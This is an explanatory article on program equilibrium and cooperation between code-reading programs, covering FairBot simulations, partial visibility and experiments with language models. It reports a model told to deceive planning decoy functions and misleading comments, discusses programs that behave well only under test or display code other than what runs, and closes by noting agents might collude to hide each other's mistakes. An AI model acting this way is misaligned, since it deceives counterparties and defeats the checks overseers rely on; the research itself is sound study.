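Suppose a share c of the population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots. Everyone gets 2. A rare DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot, or 3c on average, so it does better than the others only if c is above 2/3. In our table, DefectBot gets 1 from each FairBot and averages 1 + 2c, so the limit is 1/2. So a few CooperateBots are harmless, but nothing in such a population keeps c below the limit.

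The outcome after DefectBots start to spread is less clear than the objection implies. The table gives the average payoffs in three example populations, using Duclaux and colleagues' payoff values.

| CooperateBots | FairBots | DefectBots | CooperateBot gets | FairBot gets | DefectBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.70 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 10% | 85% | −0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

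DefectBots get their entire payoff from CooperateBots, which lose the most when DefectBots spread. FairBots do better than DefectBots once there are fewer than two CooperateBots for every FairBot. So if programs with higher payoffs become more common, FairBots recover as long as some have survived.

Mutual defection is also not stable under the objection's own definition, although the objection assumes it is. An equilibrium is stable under that definition if a player who occasionally switches to another program does strictly worse, while the other player still has no better program. Against DefectBot, FairBot gets the same 0 as another DefectBot would, so switching to FairBot is not strictly worse. Once some opponents are FairBots, FairBot does better than DefectBot.

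So chance can move a population away from mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. The return to cooperation may be slow, because a rare FairBot among DefectBots gains only when it meets another FairBot. If the FairBots had died out, the population would keep defecting until someone wrote a new one.

### Eight programs in competition

Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs survive in a fixed library of eight. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The other four run the opponent against simple test programs:

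- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its action.
- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that copies whatever its opponent does to it.

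Their matrix of outcomes gives Row the following payoffs when the proof-searching programs have a large enough limit.

| Row | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
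| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

FairBot's results against DBot and EBot depend on whether it can prove, within its limit, that its own search fails against DefectBot. The table assumes that it can't.

Owners may also choose between programs at random, which creates infinitely many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 "extreme" equilibria that can be mixed to produce all the others. These 21 fall into three groups.

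| Group | Extreme equilibria | What each owner submits | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | FairBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both owners submit FairBot with probability at least 1/9. CooperateBot's share can't exceed 2/3, or DefectBot would gain. In the payoff table, OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from FairBot. If CooperateBot's share is 2/3, TitForTatBot's can be at most 2/9, because 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/9 = 2. That leaves 1/9 for FairBot. FairBot is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria, and it can also form one by itself.

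A population may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even if one exists, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with randomly chosen starting shares of each program. They used replicator dynamics, in which a program's share grows when its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below.

All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot all survived in 955 of them. In the other 45, FairBot survived with only TitForTatBot in 30, with only CooperateBot in 7, and alone in 8. FairBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%, so selection didn't remove the more trusting programs once the exploiters were gone.

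### Changing the library or the assumption about proofs

Removing CUPOD from the library made no difference to this result. Adding two programs designed to cause trouble reduced the share of populations reaching full cooperation to 97.5%. One of them, DupocTrollBot, defects against opponents with FairBot's exact text and cooperates with all others. DefectBot scores 3 against it and FairBot scores 0, which can make FairBots rare. In 23 of the 1,000 runs, the population was still at full defection after a very long simulation.

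When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and its mirror image DIMDID, every population reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC takes the same actions as FairBot against the original eight programs, but its text is different, so DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it. Adding a comment to FairBot would also be enough to avoid DupocTrollBot's defection.

If FairBot can prove that its search fails against DefectBot, it cooperates with DBot and EBot, and both cooperate in return. With the original eight programs, 95.9% of populations then reached full cooperation, and the other 41 populations were still defecting at the end. The group of fully cooperative equilibria still exists, along with two new equilibria with partial cooperation.

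Duclaux and colleagues say that their conclusions don't depend on which assumption is right. That is fair for where most populations end up, but the assumption does affect how many CooperateBots a population can tolerate. DBot now gets 2 from FairBot and 3 from CooperateBot, so it gains in any population of only those two, however few the CooperateBots. With 10% CooperateBots, for instance, a rare DBot gets 2.1. TitForTatBots can prevent this because DBot loses 1 against each of them, but there must be at least one for every three CooperateBots.

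### What a fixed library leaves untested

Replicator dynamics only changes the shares of programs already present, and those shares stop changing if all the remaining programs have equal payoffs. The simulations therefore leave out the random drift and the new programs that the LessWrong objection depends on. They show that FairBots usually win when they start alongside the exploiters, but not that a cooperative population would keep enough FairBots for thousands of generations.

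The results also depend on which programs the libraries include. None includes PrudentBot, which would outscore FairBots and CooperateBots in any mix of the two if it could find the proofs it needs. If a share c of the population were CooperateBots, a rare PrudentBot would average 2 + c, while the others would average 2. PrudentBots would then reduce the number of CooperateBots before DefectBots could exploit them. Once the CooperateBots were gone, PrudentBot would have no advantage over FairBot, and drift could start again.

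Other work allows programs to change more freely. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models write the programs, and players can rewrite their code after seeing each round's payoffs. *Parametric Open Source Games*, by Todorov, t Napel and Müller, replaces the list of programs with continuous parameters, so a player can make changes of any size. Researchers could use either approach to study gradual drift, which a library of eight programs can't represent.

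### When a program sees only part of its opponent

A program may also have to act without seeing all of its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which assigns a probability to every program in the library. The belief depends on the program the opponent submitted, but needn't identify it. With full visibility, the belief assigns probability 1 to the submitted program. With no visibility, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

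Each program works out what it would do against each possible opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose FairBot is given a 70% probability that its opponent is FairBot and a 30% probability that it is DefectBot. It would cooperate with FairBot and defect against DefectBot, so the total is 70%. FairBot cooperates if its caution is 60% but defects if it is 80%.

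With a caution of 0.6, FairBot cooperates even if the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, and its owner gets −1. FairBot can therefore now be exploited. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the programs named in the belief, and the actual opponent may be a different one.

Even if FairBot's belief about its opponent's program is correct, its proof may not predict what the opponent does. FairBot proves what that program would do if it were certain that it was facing FairBot, but the actual opponent also receives only a belief about which program it faces, and may act differently because of it.

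### Changes that the other program can't detect

Some forms of partial visibility rule out cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player might submit and any belief it might receive, there is a substitute program that takes whichever action the player wants and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without random choices have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, so the only such outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

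Suppose that both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2. Row then replaces its program with one that defects but produces the same belief in Column's program. Column's program receives the same input, so it still cooperates, and Row gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same switch works against any program Column could submit, including FairBot, because a program can't respond to a difference that isn't in its input.

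In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can defect undetectably. If Row can, Row defects in every such equilibrium. Column then defects too, because a lone cooperator gets less than the mutual-defection payoff, which Column could get by submitting DefectBot.

Duclaux and colleagues describe a player who can only test the opponent's program on certain inputs. If the program can distinguish the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and then defect in the real game. The same problem arises if the code on display isn't the code that runs.

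FairBot can therefore do without some information about its opponent, but not all. Hiding Row's comments or variable names from Column's program does no harm, because Row can't use them to defect. But if the line that determines Row's action is hidden, Row can change it to defect without being punished.

### How much does a program need to see?

Most signals lie between these extremes. Duclaux and colleagues compared two kinds, each based on a distance between programs. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. For example, FairBot and DefectBot act differently against CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot, so their distance is 3. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

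In both cases, the belief assigns more probability to programs closer to the actual opponent. A program at distance d has weight e^(−d/T), and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A larger T blurs the signal more. As T approaches 0, the probability concentrates on the actual opponent, and as T grows, it becomes nearly equal across all eight programs.

When T is 1 and the signal is behavioural, the belief about a FairBot opponent puts a probability of only 67% on FairBot, but a total of 77% on programs with which FairBot would cooperate. For a DefectBot opponent, that total is about 4%. The totals for all eight opponents are as follows.

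| Actual opponent | Probability given to programs with which FairBot would cooperate |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | 84% |
| CooperateBot | 82% |
| FairBot | 77% |
| CUPOD | 16% |
| EBot | 13% |
| DBot | 12% |
| OBot | 10% |
| DefectBot | 4% |

With a caution of 0.5, FairBot therefore treats all eight programs as it would with full visibility, although the signal removes only about 54% of its uncertainty about which program it faces. With a caution of 0.8, it would defect against a copy of itself. Two TitForTatBots would still cooperate at that level, because each assigns a total probability of 86% to programs it would cooperate with.

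Duclaux and colleagues measure visibility as the average fraction of uncertainty that a signal removes. For each level of caution, they look for the lowest visibility at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

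The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a visibility of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at and above the threshold, but no simulated population ends there.

Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, they cycle among CUPOD, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

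Unless the signal is completely uninformative, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so every switch is detectable in principle. Cooperation still fails because the differences are too small to move the total across the caution threshold. This combination of blurred signals and cautious programs is a second way for cooperation to disappear, besides the one the theorem describes.

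These results depend on FairBot being unable to prove that its search fails against DefectBot. If it can prove this, cooperation still appears at high visibility, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also exist in some ranges of low visibility, with gaps between them.

The syntactic results probably make code similarity look more reliable than it would be among programs written by competitors. Changing FairBot's instruction to cooperate into an instruction to defect creates a program that always defects but differs in structure from FairBot in only one place. The library doesn't contain this program, which would produce almost the same syntactic signal as FairBot. A behavioural signal based on the same eight opponents would assign the modified program exactly the same belief as DefectBot.

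### Can a single number replace the code?

Programs may be able to cooperate with even less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a game in which each program sees only a number that measures how different the two programs are. A typical program cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

In the main example, the programs differ only in their thresholds. Each program receives the distance between the two thresholds plus its own random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and both programs always cooperate.

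Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.8. The distance is now 0.2, so Row's program cooperates only if its random number is at most 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. Column's program still has a threshold of 1 and cooperates 80% of the time. In our payoff table, Row gets

1 + 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 2,

the same as before. Row gains 0.4 by cooperating less often but loses 0.4 because Column does too. If mutual cooperation paid 3 and a lone defector got 4, Row would get 2.8 instead of 3, so lowering the threshold would be a mistake.

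This method and CliqueBot both cooperate with programs like themselves, but with this method a small mismatch causes only a small loss. With thresholds of 1 and 0.9, the owners get 1.7 and 2 on average, whereas the owners of two slightly different CliqueBots would get 1 each. The owners still need to coordinate, because any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium. If both choose 0.5, for example, each program cooperates only half the time.

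Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff can be reached in equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure can be 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 if they don't. Whoever calculates that measure then checks for the agreed programs, as CliqueBot does by comparing texts.

More natural measures can settle who gets the better deal, a problem that left two GreedyBots defecting. The result holds for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, like our Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike, give its lowest values to copies, and reveal little when its value is high. Under these conditions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for both. A player who got less could do better by submitting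 a copy of the other's program.

Learning programs don't necessarily find these equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets −5 for mutual defection and −1 for full cooperation. The networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended in mutual defection, because responding to similarity doesn't help unless the opponent does so too.

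The result changed when each network first trained against copies of itself and against random networks. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair ended up cooperating partially, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this first stage, but less after they trained against each other.

In these experiments, the score measures how the two networks act. If a player could change a program's action without changing the score, players would again gain by defecting, as the theorem on undetectable deviations implies. So the score has to come from a source that neither player can manipulate and concern the decision at hand.

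In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that some language models don't check this. They told each of nine models how similar it was to its opponent, as a percentage, and asked it to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every percentage. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never cooperated when the similarity was higher.

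Many of the models reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice. If an opponent would copy a switch from cooperation to defection with probability b, defecting in our table yields 3 − 2b on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when b is above 1/2. In a program equilibrium, an owner's switch changes the opponent's input, but here the model cannot affect the score or the opponent, so causal decision theory would still recommend defection.

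Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the scores supposedly came from. Some scores were said to come from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, so they contained no information about how the opponent would act. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when such a score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly identified it as noise, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

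## What does this mean for AI systems in use?

Some of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because of a similarity score that was unrelated to how their opponent would act. The proof-based work suggests a better rule, under which agents from different developers need a shared condition for cooperation that each can check, but not shared code.

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent can each honour an agreement or cheat on it, with the payoffs in our table. If each agent honours the agreement once it has proved that the other will, both can cooperate, even if the companies wrote them separately. But the companies have to settle what counts as honouring the agreement. Each agent also has to be able to read the other's code, and the agents' proof systems need to have enough in common.

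Critch expects results like these to matter in practice because agents can increasingly inspect one another's workings. For example, software can read other software's source code, and a company can read another company's bylaws. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious, and their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible without showing that it is practical.

Duclaux and colleagues consider the proof search computationally impractical even for programs of a few lines. AI systems in use are far larger, and they differ from the programs in the theorems in several other ways.

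### Predicting what a large neural network will do

Many AI agents consist of ordinary code around a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. As with any program that halts, a complete record of one run proves what the network does on that input. But the record is very long, and each input needs its own. A short proof covering many inputs would have to use some regularity in the parameters, and ordinary training doesn't aim to produce such regularity.

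Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network can't simply take another's parameters as input. The first network would have to be large enough to process all those parameters. If the second network also had to read the first, it would need to grow in turn, and so on.

Parameters also describe behaviour poorly, because many different sets of them produce the same behaviour. For example, ten units in one layer can appear in 3,628,800 different orders without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. A CliqueBot that compared parameter files would cooperate with only one of these versions.

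Lin and colleagues therefore replace the network with source code that one language model writes and another can read. The second model judges the code instead of proving anything about it, so the accuracy of its judgement matters. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner measured how accurate such judgements are in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers.

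They also tested versions of the programs without comments and with meaningless names for all variables, functions and classes. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models. The researchers asked all of them to think step by step except o4-mini, which reasons without being told to.

| Model | Original code | Comments removed and names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
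| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Changes that would make two CliqueBots defect lower the best models' scores by only a few percentage points. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A reader can be useful even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose Column's program asks a language model whether Row's program will cooperate, and cooperates only if the answer is yes. If the model is right with probability a whatever program Row submits, Row gets 2a on average by cooperating and 3 − 2a by defecting. Row does better by cooperating if a is above 3/4. At 85% accuracy, Row gets 1.7 by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting.

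This calculation assumes that Row can't influence how often the model is wrong. The programs in the library weren't written to fool a language model, but an opponent could try many defecting programs and submit one that the model misclassifies as a cooperator. A proof in a sound system protects against this, but high average accuracy doesn't.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyze this code were so unsuccessful that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

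A developer could also keep the neural network out of the final decision. The supplier's network might negotiate prices and delivery dates while a short ordinary program decides whether to honour the agreement. The retailer's agent would then need a proof only about the short program. This works if cooperating is a simple action, such as releasing a payment, but not if the network's own output has to be cooperative, as when the supplier promises honest advice.

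### Whether the code on display is the code that runs

FairBot's proof is about the program text it receives. If the supplier displays a cooperative program but runs one that cheats, the retailer's agent can correctly prove that the displayed program will cooperate and still end up with 0.

An exact comparison like CliqueBot's can check whether the supplier's computer has loaded the displayed code. Some computer chips can sign a fingerprint of the program they have loaded, a technique called remote attestation. The retailer can compare this fingerprint with one calculated from the displayed code. The two copies should be identical, so even an added comment changes the fingerprint and shows up as a mismatch. If the fingerprints match, the retailer's agent can look for a proof about what the program does, however the supplier wrote it.

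Even with attestation, the retailer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust the supplier not to intercept the program's output.

The experiments with language models avoid this problem because the researchers' own software receives and runs both programs. Two companies could likewise give their programs to a third party to run. In 2023, Sun and colleagues studied cryptographic systems that enforce commitments without a central operator. Lin and colleagues point to these systems as another option, but note that they bring new security risks.

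### Inputs that the other program can't see

In the program game, a program's only input is its opponent's code. A language-model agent receives instructions from its owner and may look up confidential records before it acts, so its action may depend on more than its code.

Suppose the supplier's agent honours the agreement unless its owner sends a private message telling it to cheat. Its action depends on the message as well as its code, so a FairBot acting for the retailer can't prove from the code that it will cooperate, and therefore defects. If the owner never sends the message, the supplier's agent cooperates anyway, and the supplier gets 0 while the retailer gets 3.

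The supplier can avoid this by keeping private inputs out of the decision to honour the agreement. For example, its agent might use confidential cost data to propose a price, but have no instruction that lets the data affect whether it delivers. A proof can then show that the agent delivers regardless of the data, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner get a similar separation by having a language model write a program before play begins. The model may have private instructions to deceive its opponent, but they can't change what the program does once it has been submitted. An agent that consults a language model when it decides loses this protection unless the other side can see the whole prompt.

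Private information can also affect which agreement the players should make. If only the supplier knows its costs, the retailer can't tell whether a demand for a higher price is reasonable. Lin and colleagues cite 2023 work by DiGiovanni and Clifton, who found that players can reach efficient outcomes by committing to disclose private information under certain conditions. The other player still has to be able to verify the information it receives.

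### Updates after inspection

A proof about one version of a program doesn't carry over to the next. If the retailer inspects the supplier's agent once and then tells its own agent always to cooperate, the retailer's agent is now a CooperateBot, and the supplier can exploit it by updating its own agent to defect.

FairBot doesn't have this weakness if it receives the other program's current code each time it plays. But it then has to search for a new proof each time, and an update that makes the code harder to analyse could end the cooperation.

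In the games run by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, both the language models and the programs they write can inspect the opponent's code. Between rounds, each model can read the opponent's last program before writing a new one, and the new programs receive each other's code when they run. A program that relies on what its model read may therefore respond to an outdated version, while one that reads the code it receives can respond to the current version.

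Two companies could agree that their agents will stop cooperating after any update until they have inspected the new version. Without such a rule, a company could pass the inspection and change its agent the next day.

### Opponents that won't show their code

If an opponent does not disclose its code, FairBot defects because it cannot prove that the opponent will cooperate. The opponent then gets at most 1, but it could get 2 by disclosing a program that provably cooperates. This gives owners a reason to disclose their code. But the gain from disclosure in our table is only 1, and a company may lose more than that if its code reveals trade secrets or security flaws.

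Many companies let others query a model but keep its parameters secret. In other cases, as Duclaux and colleagues note, agents may know little about each other except that they come from the same model family or company. Outsiders can test a model without seeing its parameters, but tests deter defection only if the model can't tell them apart from the real interaction. This follows from the theorem on undetectable deviations. Outsiders can also use similarity scores, but these have the weaknesses that Kundu and colleagues found.

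Glass argues that one party usually knows another's strategy from a description produced by an investigation, not from the source code. An inspector bound to secrecy could read the supplier's code and report only whether it meets the agreed condition. The retailer would then have to trust the inspector, who would face all the difficulties of analysing the agent. If the supplier writes the description itself, the retailer also needs some assurance that the agent follows it.

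### Programs written by language models

Whether language models would write cooperative programs is a separate question. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs for both players in two repeated games. They did ten runs of ten rounds each. In every round, the model described a strategy for each player in words, then wrote a Python program to carry it out.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated ten times per round. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour.

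The researchers told the model either to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where that helped. GPT-4o then classified each program by how it responded to the opponent's previous program.

Players with the cooperative objective mostly wrote programs that defended against exploitation. They sometimes copied ideas from the opponent and rarely tried to exploit it. Players with the deceptive objective tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Players who simply maximised their score mixed defence and exploitation.

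The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round, when the model had no earlier program to study. After that, code reading fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat.

Programs whose cooperation doesn't depend on how the other program is written give up some advantages of reading code. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 each over ten repetitions, but one that defects in the last repetition earns 32 against ordinary tit for tat. So two ordinary tit-for-tat programs aren't a program equilibrium in this game. Reading the opponent's code could reveal the planned defection before play begins.

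In one run of the Coin Game, a player with the deceptive objective wrote a plan to predict the opponent's next step, choose the best reply, and hide this with a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program contained neither, partly because the coding instructions forbade comments, and its prediction step is easy to find. A model can therefore plan to deceive a reader and still produce a readable program, though a more capable model might not fail in the same way.

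Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which of three objectives would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, simple score maximisation displaced the cooperative and deceptive objectives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive objective could take over, depending on the starting shares. These calculations compare only three objectives, given as instructions to one model, so they don't test whether the resulting programs could resist every possible replacement.

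A smaller experiment bears more directly on cooperation between differently written programs. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write pairs of programs that cooperate with similar code. It wrote the two programs in each pair separately, from the same instructions, and they played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Across ten pairs, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After rounds in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

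The programs therefore cooperated even when their code differed, but the experiment doesn't show that they did so because they compared code. The instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat. Two programs that did this could cooperate throughout without reading each other's code. A Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, between programs from different models, would be a better test because the programs would have no earlier moves to respond to.

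Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they say it is an open question whether code from language models can meet safety requirements that a machine can check. Their results are evidence about reading and writing strategic code, not about proof-based cooperation.

### Policies written in response to other policies

A policy is a rule that determines an agent's action in each situation. In Lin and colleagues' method, a language model receives the source code of one player's policy and writes the best policy it can in response for the other player. It then improves this second policy using error messages and the scores from trial games. Next, the players switch roles, and the model revises the first policy while the second stays fixed.

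They tested the method with o4-mini on three games where both players always get the same payoff. The Climbing Game is probably the hardest to coordinate in, and it gives each player the following payoffs:

| | Column plays 0 | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The players do best if both choose 0, but a player who chooses 0 while the other chooses 1 gets −30. The policies immediately reached the best outcome, with a combined payoff of 22, and did the same in a simpler coordination game, where the best combined payoff is 6. In the third game, two pairs of choices were equally good, and the players settled on one of them after a single update.

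In games like the Climbing Game, both players want the same thing, so neither has a reason to cheat. A player who can read the other's policy also knows what the other will choose, and so has little difficulty with these games. Both players choosing 0 in the Climbing Game is already an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on programs reading each other.

The final policies from one run of that game don't read any code and always return action 0. A comment in Row's policy reads, "I am matching your cooperation. Please keep playing 0." But if Column switched to action 1, Row's policy would still play 0, and both would get −30 until the language model wrote a new reply. The language model responds to the other policy only while writing, not when the finished policy runs.

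Lin and colleagues also tried a cooperative foraging task on a five-by-five grid. Two agents have to stand next to a piece of food and load it at the same time, and they score more if they finish quickly. Some games came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average varied widely and fell during later updates. The method therefore returned the policies from the 16th update, which had scored best. In the printed policies, each agent checks whether its partner has recently moved towards a piece of food, and again doesn't read the partner's code.

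An appendix to the paper restates the proof that two FairBots cooperate and form a program equilibrium, but the experiments include no Prisoner's Dilemma and no proof search. They show that a language model can write good replies to visible policies when interests coincide, but they don't test whether two such policies would cooperate if each could gain by defecting.

### Strategies written in plain language

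Glass tested players whose interests conflict, using strategies written in plain language instead of code. In each interaction, one player receives 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. The players then switch roles. Each player's strategy is a short document describing when that player would share, and a language model reads both documents to decide what happens.

Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less the more a player has. Over both interactions, Row's payoffs are as follows.

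| | Column shares | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Row takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which sharing is cooperation and taking is defection. Glass entered nine strategies, including Generous, which always shares, Selfish, which always takes, and Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Mirror is therefore like an informal version of FairBot.

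Mirror had the highest total, 59.06, and Selfish had the lowest, 40.43. In seven of Mirror's eight pairings with other strategies, all but the one with Selfish, both players shared. Both players also shared in 19 of the 36 pairings of different strategies overall, so these strategies could cooperate without having the same text.

Mirror's rule doesn't mention proof, so two Mirrors could both share or both take and still follow it. Claude Opus 4.6, which made the decisions, chose to share. With two FairBots, the outcome follows from their code by Löb's theorem, whereas with two Mirrors it depends on how the model interprets the rule.

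GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. Those two models agreed with each other in about 94% of cases. But within each tournament, a single model interpreted both players' strategies. Companies would probably use their own models, and if one model interpreted a circular rule as "share" and the other interpreted it as "take", the player who shared would get 3.43.

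The modal agents of Barasz and colleagues are written in a special logical language. Glass regards proof-based cooperation as limited to such agents, but Critch's theorem also covers ordinary programs with limited proof search. The more serious obstacle for those programs is the amount of computation the search takes. Plain-language strategies take much less computation to interpret, but they lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

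The tournament also shows why strategies need the same condition for cooperation. Cooperation Coalition takes from players who share too freely, such as Generous, because they make selfishness profitable. Chivalry treats each opponent as that opponent would treat Generous. Both strategies share with Mirror, but they take from each other, so each gets 4.11 instead of 6.87. Reading each other more accurately wouldn't help, because both strategies are working as their authors intended.

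Cooperation between AI agents can also work against the people they serve, for example when agents that should check each other's work cover up each other's mistakes.
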